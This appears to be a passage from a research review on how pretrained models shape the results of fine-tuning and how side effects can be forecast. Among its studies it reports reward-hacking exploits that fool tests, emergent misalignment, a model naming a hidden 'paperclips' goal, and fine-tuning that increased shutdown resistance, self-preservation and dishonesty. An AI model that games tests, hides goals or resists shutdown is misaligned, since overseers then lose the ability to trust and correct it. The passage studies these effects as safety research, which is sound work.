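### A network in which the balance can be calculated

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* works out the balance between old and new features exactly, for diagonal linear networks. Such a network returns a weighted sum of its inputs,

f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each coefficient β comes from multiplying a first-layer weight by a second-layer weight. (To allow negative coefficients, the network has two such products per input and subtracts one from the other.) Each input plays the role of a feature. After pretraining, the researchers keep the first-layer weights, adjusted so that the network's output starts at zero, and reset the second-layer weights to a small value. Pretraining can then influence fine-tuning only through the sizes of the first-layer weights, which are large for the features that pretraining used.

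If there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data. The researchers prove that training finds the set with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty on each feature depends on a single number. When the second layer restarts at zero, this number is proportional to

a = c (1 + λ) (1 + √(1 + (β/c)²))

Here β is the coefficient that pretraining gave the feature, and c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. λ compares the sizes of the two layers' weights at that time. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative if the second layer's weights were larger. Fine-tuning can easily use a feature with a large a. Since a increases with the size of β, features that pretraining relied on are easier to use than new ones.

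The relative scale λ also decides how much cheap features count. Suppose pretraining left one feature with a coefficient of 1 and another with 0, and c was 0.001. A fine-tuner trains the network to return 1 on the input (1, 2). Either feature could do this alone, but the new one would need a coefficient of only 0.5, because it is twice as strong in this input. Solving for the lowest penalty gives these coefficients:

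| λ before pretraining | Old feature | New feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| −0.999 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

On an input that contains only the new feature, (0, 1), one network returns almost 0 and the other returns 0.35. Yet both computed the same function at the end of pretraining and had the same pretraining loss, because λ affects only how these networks divide each coefficient between their layers.

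The researchers varied the initial weights and found four regimes. They call fine-tuning lazy if the features stay fixed, as in the linear regime, and rich if the features adapt to the new task.

| Regime | Solutions that fine-tuning favours | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Many features, mainly those from pretraining | The new task uses the same features as pretraining |
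| Rich, independent of pretraining | A few features, old or new | The new task uses a few new features |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | A few features, mainly from pretraining | The new task uses a few of the features from pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Many features, old or new | Pretraining brings no benefit |

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* proves that there is a partial trade-off between the preference for features from pretraining and the preference for few features, so no choice of initial weights maximizes both. The best initial weights therefore depend on how the new task relates to pretraining, which a developer may not know when pretraining begins.

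The amount of pretraining data matters too. With little data, the network learns the pretraining features so inaccurately that fine-tuning can reuse hardly anything, and λ makes little difference. λ matters more as the data increases, especially if the new task needs different features. When pretraining is imperfect, a negative λ can help even if both tasks use the same features, because it lets fine-tuning correct what pretraining got slightly wrong. The formulas for the error on new examples come from the replica method in statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but they closely matched simulations.

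To test whether this applies to ordinary networks, the researchers pretrained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. They then fine-tuned it to distinguish the remaining two, and repeated this for 50 random choices of classes. As in the theory, the network generalized better if its earlier layers had started with smaller weights than usual, and worse if all its weights had started larger. Shrinking the last layer before fine-tuning helped when the number of examples was moderate. Smaller weights in the earlier layers also helped when the fine-tuning data was photographs of house numbers instead. Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic showed a similar pattern.

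However, the ordering of the individual settings was not always consistent, and the experiments did not control how many features the two tasks shared. They therefore did not test the theory's more distinctive prediction that the same initial weights should help on some tasks and hurt on others. A finding that smaller early weights usually help could have other explanations.

### Which differences between models the evidence reveals

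The argument's second premise was that pretrained models differ in ways that matter for fine-tuning but cannot be inferred from their data, architecture and loss. The city models directly support this premise, but mainly for generalization beyond the kind of problem used in training.

How well the recipe predicts fine-tuning also depends on what the recipe includes. In the diagonal network, the developer sets λ before pretraining, and someone who knew λ and the data could calculate the result of fine-tuning without inspecting any weights. A description that lists only the data, architecture and loss omits λ, but a complete recipe would include it. A complete recipe would also include the random seed, but no known method can calculate from a seed the map that a transformer will form, so at present the differences that seeds produce can be found only once the model exists.

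The premise remains an extrapolation for large models. Mehri and Schütze studied models of up to 27 billion weights, and their results give good reason to think that existing features shape what fine-tuning learns at that scale. But a relation that is readable in one large model may well be readable in most others, in which case a forecaster could use measurements from an open model to predict the fine-tuning of a closed one. Researchers would have to compare large models that differ in as few ways as the city models did to find out how far this works, and pretraining many copies of a large model is very expensive.

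## What the pretrained model already finds likely

A pretrained model's existing features make some things easier to learn than others, but several behaviours can often fit the same training data or earn the same reward. Which of these behaviours fine-tuning produces depends partly on the model's prior, meaning how likely each behaviour was before fine-tuning.

The word "prior" has two senses. In the first, a prior is the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. Anyone who can run the model can estimate these by sampling. If 30 of 1,000 sampled solutions to a coding problem cheat on the tests, the prior probability of cheating on that problem is about 3%.

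A prior in the second sense is a tendency to favour some explanations of the training data over others. GPT-4o could have fitted the 6,000 insecure-code examples either by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming malicious in general. Researchers cannot measure this tendency by sampling from the model before training, so they have to infer it from other evidence.

The outputs a pretrained model finds likely do not determine how it will generalize from new training data. For example, the diagonal linear networks with different relative scales gave identical outputs after pretraining but generalized differently from the same new example.

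### The best response to a reward

The first sense has an exact theory for one common kind of reward training. A model that only maximizes reward tends to collapse into repeating a few high-scoring responses, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Let p0(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to response x on some prompt, p(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

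Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p0(x))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from p0, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p0(x)) + β log Z. Substituting that for r(x) in the objective leaves

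β log Z − β Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p*(x))

Training cannot change the first term. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore p*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that the result was already known in research on control.

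Suppose β is 0.25, and a coding problem has an honest solution and an exploit that fools the tests. Both earn a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. The factor exp(1/0.25) is about 54.6, so the honest solution and the exploit both become 54.6 times as likely relative to the other responses. Two models that differ only in which of the two they initially prefer end up as follows:

| Response | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
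|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 10% | 79% | 1% | 8% |
| Exploit | 1% | 8% | 10% | 79% |
| Anything else | 89% | 13% | 89% | 13% |

Both models' average reward rose from 0.11 before training to 0.87 after it. A developer who watched only the reward would see no difference between them, although one is mostly honest and the other mostly cheats.

Changing β would not help. The honest solution and the exploit earn the same reward, so the odds between them stay at 10 to 1 however weak the penalty is. The penalty would matter if the exploit earned more. In the first model, the exploit would need 0.58 more reward than the honest solution to become as common at a β of 0.25, but only 0.12 more at a β of 0.05.

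A forecaster only needs to run the pretrained model, sort its responses and reweight them to predict this optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that one can also approximate such a target distribution without training, for instance by generating responses and discarding the unacceptable ones. However, rare strategies take many samples to find. A 95% chance of seeing a strategy requires about 300 samples if it appears in 1% of responses, and about 3 million if it appears in one in a million. Someone also has to recognize the exploit when it appears.

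### Training that does not reach the optimum

Real training may not reach the optimum. The optimum may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce, and developers often stop before training converges. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a chosen distance from the pretrained model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain some regularities in training, such as the average reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

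The result of an incomplete training run can depend on the prior even more than the optimum does. For example, a model might have only three weights, which are scores for the three rows of the table, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If plain gradient ascent raises the average reward without a penalty, each score changes at a rate of p(x) times the difference between r(x) and the average reward. When two responses have the same above-average reward, the more likely one therefore gains faster. In the first model, by the time the other responses have fallen to 13%, the honest solution has 86% and the exploit has 1.3%, so the odds between them have grown from 10 to 1 to about 67 to 1.

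Reinforcement learning can also reward only responses the model generates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, notes that a model too weak to produce an exploit cannot learn to use it. The review also cites experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted learning to cheat even after researchers primed it to.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found another departure from the formula. Reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 and Llama models more likely to solve a mathematics problem in a few attempts, but they could solve fewer problems than before when allowed many attempts. At the optimum, a correct answer to a training problem can never become less likely, because it earns the highest reward. So either training missed the optimum, or learning some problems made the models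 worse at others.

The formula cannot predict that second kind of effect because it treats every prompt separately. It contains nothing like the kernel, so it provides no basis for predicting a change on prompts outside the training data. In the case of emergent misalignment, it could predict how the answers to coding requests should change, but not how the answer to the question on boredom would.

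### Rewards that carry no information

If the prior matters this much, even a reward that carries no information might change a model systematically. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, which generates a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards, 21.4 with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards for incorrect answers and 13.8 with rewards for format alone. The same spurious rewards often brought no gain in Llama3 or OLMo2 models.

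Random rewards should raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, so the effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth, a token at 80% can gain 16 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing code without running it, and the share of its responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. If this habit leads to correct answers more often than the alternatives, reinforcing it raises accuracy.

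Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest instead, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that random rewards may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve answers it remembered from pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, so it had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adopts the same hypothesis.

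Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Because the new problems were long calculations rather than competition mathematics, the test does not rule out that a useful habit also contributed to the gains on MATH-500.

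Part of the improvement may have come from low starting scores rather than better mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than official or standardized evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured untrained one.

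Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. They bound the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too weak to be a useful learning signal, although it makes the model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas earlier reports found such gains mostly in Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* considers the matter unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

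The disagreement is about which property of the pretrained model produces the gain, and a forecaster would have to measure something different in each case. If the cause is a coding habit, the forecaster should count how often the model writes code. If the cause is memory, the forecaster should test the model on incomplete problems. Both measurements require only running the model, but neither is an obvious one to try before seeing the result.

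In ordinary reinforcement learning, models generate their own training examples, so a difference between Qwen and Llama could come from the examples alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ruled out this explanation for two other starting models by training both on the same responses with the same random rewards. One of them, a version of OLMo-2, still changed more than the other. This is good evidence that the starting weights affect how a model learns from given data, as well as which data it generates.

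### Choosing between explanations

The second sense of prior matters most when two explanations predict the training data equally well. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. If a careless programmer and a malicious one would be equally likely to write each of the 6,000 insecure examples, the examples leave the odds unchanged. But if the malicious one were 1% more likely to write each example, 6,000 independent examples would multiply the odds in favour of malice by about 10²⁶, enough to outweigh any plausible prior against it.

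An ideal Bayesian would therefore depend on its prior mainly when explanations agree on almost all the training data, and those are the cases that matter for spillover. For example, suppose one model writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless, and another is malicious everywhere. They can agree on every coding request and still give opposite answers to a user who says they are bored.

Gradient descent does not perform ideal Bayesian inference, and nobody has a list of a language model's candidate explanations for its training data. To use the Bayesian view for prediction, researchers need some account of what those explanations are.

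### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that the explanations are characters, an idea they credit to several earlier writers. To predict text written by and about people, a model has to learn to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

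On this account, a forecaster can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security holes into a beginner's code without being asked is more likely to be malicious than someone who does not, so a model trained on such code should become more malicious in other ways too. Writing insecure code is not evidence of malice if the user asked for it, which would explain why the controls with stated reasons produced so little misalignment on the standard questions.

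Marks and colleagues cite several other results that fit this pattern. After training on archaic bird names, a model said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. Another group trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German.

Some behaviour also resembles pretraining text more than anything a developer would reward. When the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning as a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. They think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this goal. However, the prompt already implied that the model had a secret goal, so the result shows which goal the model associates with such a character,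 not that the Assistant normally has one.

Evidence from inside the models points the same way: post-trained models largely reuse features from pretraining, including the ones that represent characters' traits.

### How much the persona account can predict

The account predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Insecure code could come from a malicious character, an incompetent one or a sarcastic one, and a forecaster needs to know how probable each one is under the particular model. Without those probabilities, the account cannot explain why the same data affected some GPT models more than others. Versions of the idea had circulated since 2022, yet emergent misalignment still surprised the researchers whom Betley's team surveyed.

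It is also hard to find a result that would refute this account. Models sometimes make mistakes that no human character would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the underlying model's limited ability to simulate a sensible character. That may well be right, but an account that can explain unhumanlike behaviour as failed simulation rules out fewer results than it appears to.

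In a stricter version, fine-tuning only updates the model's beliefs about which character is speaking. This version makes more specific predictions, but Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user was about to flip a coin. On heads, the Assistant would calculate a probability for two dice, and on tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of this test, the pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A change in beliefs about the Assistant's character should not change how likely the model finds heads or tails, so either post-training had changed something else as well, or the Assistant's preferences had affected text by other speakers.

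Even if every behaviour comes from some character, the training data may not determine which one. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both fit the data, but only the first might make the model dishonest elsewhere. To predict which one training will produce, a forecaster needs to know how likely each one is under the pretrained model.

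In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead treat the character as something that a model acquires in fine-tuning. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models either on answers written in the voice of an evil character or on ordinary bad advice. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the bad advice, which caused almost none by their fairly narrow measure. The persona account would also predict this difference, because an openly evil answer is better evidence of an evil character than a merely wrong answer is. Since Su and colleagues did not vary pretraining, their results cannot show whether fine-tuning selected an existing character or built a new one.

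### Changing the pretraining text

A more direct test of a prior's influence is to pretrain versions of a model on different text, then fine-tune them all in the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, varying the pretraining text about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, longer text in a stage called midtraining.

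For one version, the researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of the training text. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations choosing the harmful option for one version and the good option for the other, and they ranged from news articles to science fiction. The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 questions that each offered an AI assistant an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the assistant could make its successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

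The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
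| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same post-training on about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

The table shows a change in the prior in the first sense. Tice and colleagues define their "alignment prior" similarly, as a distribution over behaviours. The change has a simple source, since for each article question the model had read an average of 2,815 documents about AIs that chose the good option in a similar situation. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, which covered new situations but still asked for the same kind of choice.

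The gap after post-training does not by itself show a prior in the second sense. One model started post-training with a far lower rate of misaligned choices than the other and ended with a lower rate, as would happen if the added documents were just extra training data whose effect partly survived. To isolate a preference between explanations, one would want two models that behave alike before fine-tuning but differently after learning from the same ambiguous data.

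One model was trained on extra text about misaligned AIs before post-training. At that stage, it made misaligned choices on 51% of the article questions, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After post-training, its rate was lower than the ordinary model's. If the effect of the extra text had simply persisted, the rate should have stayed higher. The text seems instead to have changed how the model responded to post-training, perhaps by giving it a clearer representation of bad behaviour for post-training to suppress. Each model was trained with only one random seed, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

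Including text about malign AIs throughout pretraining made the finished assistant less malign, though Marks and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on such text makes the assistant more malign.

### Adding the text late

Tice and colleagues also varied when they added the synthetic documents to training. Some models had the same pretraining as the ordinary model, then trained on about 500 million tokens of the documents during midtraining. Others trained on the documents only after midtraining, as half of another billion tokens. Adding the documents late isolates their effect better, because the models being compared share most of their training.

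Before post-training, text added later had larger effects in both directions. After post-training, the model trained on text about aligned AIs throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The model trained on such text only at the very end did so 15.2% of the time, with roughly a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Some late additions of text about misaligned AIs also left a lasting increase in misaligned choices. A small amount of recent text can therefore have nearly as much effect as ten times more spread over pretraining, which suggests ordinary learning from recent examples. This learning does not require a deep expectation about what AIs are like, though the results don't rule one out.

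In a similar study of mathematics, described by Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models extra midtraining on high-quality mathematical text. The models did better at mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning. This shows that earlier text affects the final result, but again the models already differed before reinforcement learning began, and that may account for the whole difference afterwards.

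Emergent misalignment would be a stronger test of the second sense, since the fine-tuning data are consistent with both a narrow and a broad change in the model. If fine-tuning favours more familiar characters, pretraining on thousands of documents about well-behaved AIs might make the narrow change more likely. Tice and colleagues tried this and found that their alignment pretraining did not reduce emergent misalignment, even though it greatly improved how the models answered questions about AI behaviour. The models were small, and the researchers call for more rigorous attempts.

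## Whether an input must be understood or only measured

A theory of fine-tuning requires facts about the pretrained model, such as its kernel, features or prior, but a forecaster may not need to understand them. A ship's pilot can measure the water's depth with a sounding line without knowing how the seabed formed. If running or measuring the pretrained model supplies every input a forecaster needs, predicting fine-tuning is limited only by the resources those runs and measurements require.

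### Fine-tuning a copy

One can avoid theory by copying the weights, fine-tuning the copy and testing it. The copy has every relevant property of θ0, including those nobody has named. It is hard to find a better method for small runs and known tests. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used it in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They used search programs to write or select 9,119 candidate datasets of about 150 examples each, fine-tuned the model on each dataset, and kept the 6,575 that raised one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed.

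One of these datasets consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The researchers found this because they were testing for distress, which a developer using the same data for another purpose would have had no reason to do. Ye and colleagues also cite a commercial case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a business-skills dataset that turned out, after deployment, to have made the model more dishonest.

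A program can search for differences that nobody specified. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a method that gives the original and the changed model the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another language model then uses the hypothesis to guess which model wrote each new answer, and a statistical test discards hypotheses that don't help. When the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, the method identified the persona in every run, even from prompts about other subjects.

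But a persona set by an instruction affects almost every answer. Narrower changes are harder to catch, because the method can detect them only if the prompts touch on them. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes might well look harmless on prompts that never mentioned fishing.

A single trial also uses only one random seed, and some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found did not reproduce their side effect when the researchers trained on them again. A full trial of a long run costs as much as the run itself. A developer can save money by using a shorter trial or a smaller model, but must then predict whether the result will carry over to the full run.

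### Computing the kernel

If training stays linear, the kernel gives the result, and its definition is simple enough that it could be computed from the weights. The difficulty seems to be its size. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens returns 150,000 numbers at every position, so it has 1.5 × 10⁸ outputs on a text of 1,000 tokens. The kernel between two such texts is a table with an entry for every pair of outputs, which makes about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ entries, or 45 petabytes at two bytes each. The 6,000 insecure-code examples would need about 18 million such tables, one for each pair.

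Nobody has to store these tables, however. Let J(x) be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the outputs on x. The kernel between x and x′ is J(x) J(x′)ᵀ, and the linear formula only ever multiplies it by a list of coefficients c:

J(x) (J(x′)ᵀ c)

The bracket is a weighted sum of gradients, with only one entry per weight. One backward pass computes it, as in an ordinary training step. Multiplying it by J(x) gives the rate at which the outputs on x change as the weights move in that direction. Computing this product with standard software takes about as much computation as running the model a few times.

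The formula also contains the inverse of K(X, X), but an iterative solver can find the coefficients from products of the same kind. Each iteration takes one pass through the training data and roughly as much compute as a pass of fine-tuning. The complete kernel forecast is therefore feasible wherever fine-tuning is, but it takes about as much compute as the run it would replace, and it fails if training does not stay linear.

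A forecaster who has the resulting weight change can find its effect on any new input with one more product, but someone still has to choose the input and what to measure. None of the model's 150,000 outputs per position is a harm score, so the measurement needs a stand-in. One possible stand-in is how much more likely the model is to produce a harmful answer than a harmless one. Ye and colleagues used a similar stand-in in one of their search methods, but first had to write reference answers for every test prompt.

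A developer could compute the gradients for many test prompts in advance and use random projection to shrink each one to, say, 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving inner products. The projected gradients for a million prompts would fit in about 8 gigabytes, and the developer could compare every new dataset with all of them. The typical error in an inner product would be about 1.6% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, which could hide weak overlaps.

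A kernel measured on a million prompts predicts the effect of fine-tuning on other prompts only if they resemble the ones measured. To know whether they do, the forecaster needs some description of which inputs the model treats alike. The choice of test inputs may therefore prevent prediction, even though the size of the kernel does not.

### Fitting a statistical predictor

A forecaster can also record the results of many fine-tuning runs and fit a formula to them. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with low-rank updates, varying the dataset and the training settings. They recorded each fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and fitted decision trees to predict it from 24 numbers. Fourteen of these describe properties of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates.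 The other 10 come from a probe consisting of the first 100 training steps, and include gradient size and loss stability.

On 370 held-out runs, the root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the true score. The error was 3.50 points with only the dataset description and 3.38 with only the probe. Extrapolating the loss from the same 100 steps gave an error of 7.43. The probe took less than eight minutes on average, while a full run took about three GPU-hours.

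This is good evidence that measurement can be enough. The probe captures how θ0 responds to the data, and nobody has to know why. But part of what the predictor detects is simply damage to the model. Only 38% of the held-out runs scored above 55%, and one failed run that the researchers examined scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Instability in the first 100 steps is a natural warning sign of such a failure, but subtler changes may occur without early instability.

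The researchers fitted a separate predictor for each new model rather than reusing the fitted one. They used 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 450 on Qwen2-0.5B, and the errors were 5.02 and 3.75 points, respectively. They attribute the larger errors to the smaller number of runs. As long as θ0 stays the same, a predictor can learn its influence from past results, but each new model requires new runs. The researchers did not test side effects, though they did predict scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with an error of 2.17 points after recording those scores for the earlier runs. Forecasting a side effect this way would require first measuring it in hundreds of fine-tuned models.

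An overlapping team, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, examined how much a longer probe can help. They divide the best possible predictor's expected squared error after c steps into two parts:

error(c) = L + V(c)

L is the uncertainty that would remain after observing the whole training run, and V(c) is the part that remains after a probe of length c but that a longer probe could remove. One argument is that once training has settled into a regular phase, V(c) falls no faster than Kc^(−α), where K and α depend on the task. If α is 0.5, halving V(c) takes a probe at least four times as long.

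They repeated fine-tuning 1,500 times at each probe length and found that the results varied by task. For sentiment classification, a probe of a few steps revealed nearly as much as a longer one. For the mathematics problems in GSM8K, much of the uncertainty remained until late in training. For tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, L dominated and longer probes barely helped.

These experiments measured how much the results varied between runs, not how accurately a predictor forecast them. They covered only one score per task, not side effects. The analysis treats the pretrained model as a fixed part of the task, so it cannot show how much uncertainty comes from not knowing θ0. The researchers warn that a task's pattern may differ in another family of models.

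Side effects are the subject of Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, such as agreeableness and power-seeking, fine-tuned models on 50 answers showing one trait, and measured the change in the other 23. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Some of the spillover was unwelcome. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened their self-preservation. The researchers then compared several ways of forecasting the spillover:

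| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models on the same data | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, best condition | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in humans | 0.32 |
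| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

The best forecast used results from other models and no information about θ0. An instruction, which requires no training, also did fairly well. Neither method involves understanding the model. Still, a correlation of 0.71 leaves many effects in the wrong order. Some of these errors may be due to chance, since the researchers ran each combination only once. The correlation may also be higher than it would be for unrelated models, because two of the three models were versions of the same one.

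### Asking the model

One method that takes less work is to put some of the fine-tuning examples in the model's prompt and observe how its answers to other questions change. Hunter and colleagues tried this with eight examples. The changes had a correlation of 0.67 with fine-tuning spillover in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.16 in the post-trained version. So the method may work worst on the post-trained assistants that most people fine-tune.

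It is unclear whether putting training examples in a prompt would reveal emergent misalignment. Some researchers report that fine-tuning on insecure code causes misalignment but putting examples of it in a prompt does not. However, Li and colleagues cite a paper by Afonin and colleagues titled *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, so this difference probably does not hold for every model and dataset.

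One experiment tried to train Qwen3-4B-Base to make better predictions of this kind. The researchers collected bad advice in 100 areas, such as careers and finance. They fine-tuned copies of the model on some areas and recorded the copies' answers to questions from other areas. They then trained the original model to give the same answers when the advice appeared only as examples in its prompt. On areas left out of this training, the model predicted the harmfulness of a fine-tuned copy's answers more accurately than it had before the training. A model with 0.5 billion weights did worse on the same test than a baseline that ignored which area the copy had trained on.

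The researchers stress that these predictions were not very hard. Anyone who has noticed that bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in others could make them. They also tried to produce generalization that a human could not predict, but failed in models of up to 14 billion weights, so they could not test the method where it would be most useful. In one example, a model fine-tuned on answers such as "Danzig", the former German name of Gdańsk, later named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The trained predictor answered Belgium and Montenegro.

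Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it has to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that such training greatly improved models' predictions of how readily they agree with statements, but also changed how readily they agreed. On another test, predictions improved partly because the training had made the model's behaviour more typical, so an average over other models predicted it better too. A developer can avoid this by leaving the original model unchanged and using the trained copy only to predict the original's behaviour. But the copy's weights then differ from the original's, so it has no obvious advantage over any other well-trained forecaster.

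Asking the models how fine-tuning them on one trait would affect another gave the weakest forecasts in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better, even though it gave the same forecasts for all three models. The models therefore showed no sign of special knowledge about themselves. However, Claude is much more capable, which may have hidden a small advantage that the models gained from self-knowledge.

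A forecaster can also try to predict side effects from the data alone. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of their datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each one would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random choice would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. But 67% of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, so always choosing that answer would have beaten the researchers. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

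GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that some side effects can be predicted without information about θ0. The results probably understate how predictable side effects are with ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects other language models failed to predict. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was given a list of eight behaviours that included the answer, which is a large hint.

### Initial conditions and short summaries

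Every theory of motion needs initial conditions to make predictions. To predict a planet's orbit, an astronomer needs its position and velocity at some moment, but not a theory of how planets form. Likewise, needing the pretrained parameters θ0 to predict the result of fine-tuning does not make fine-tuning mysterious.

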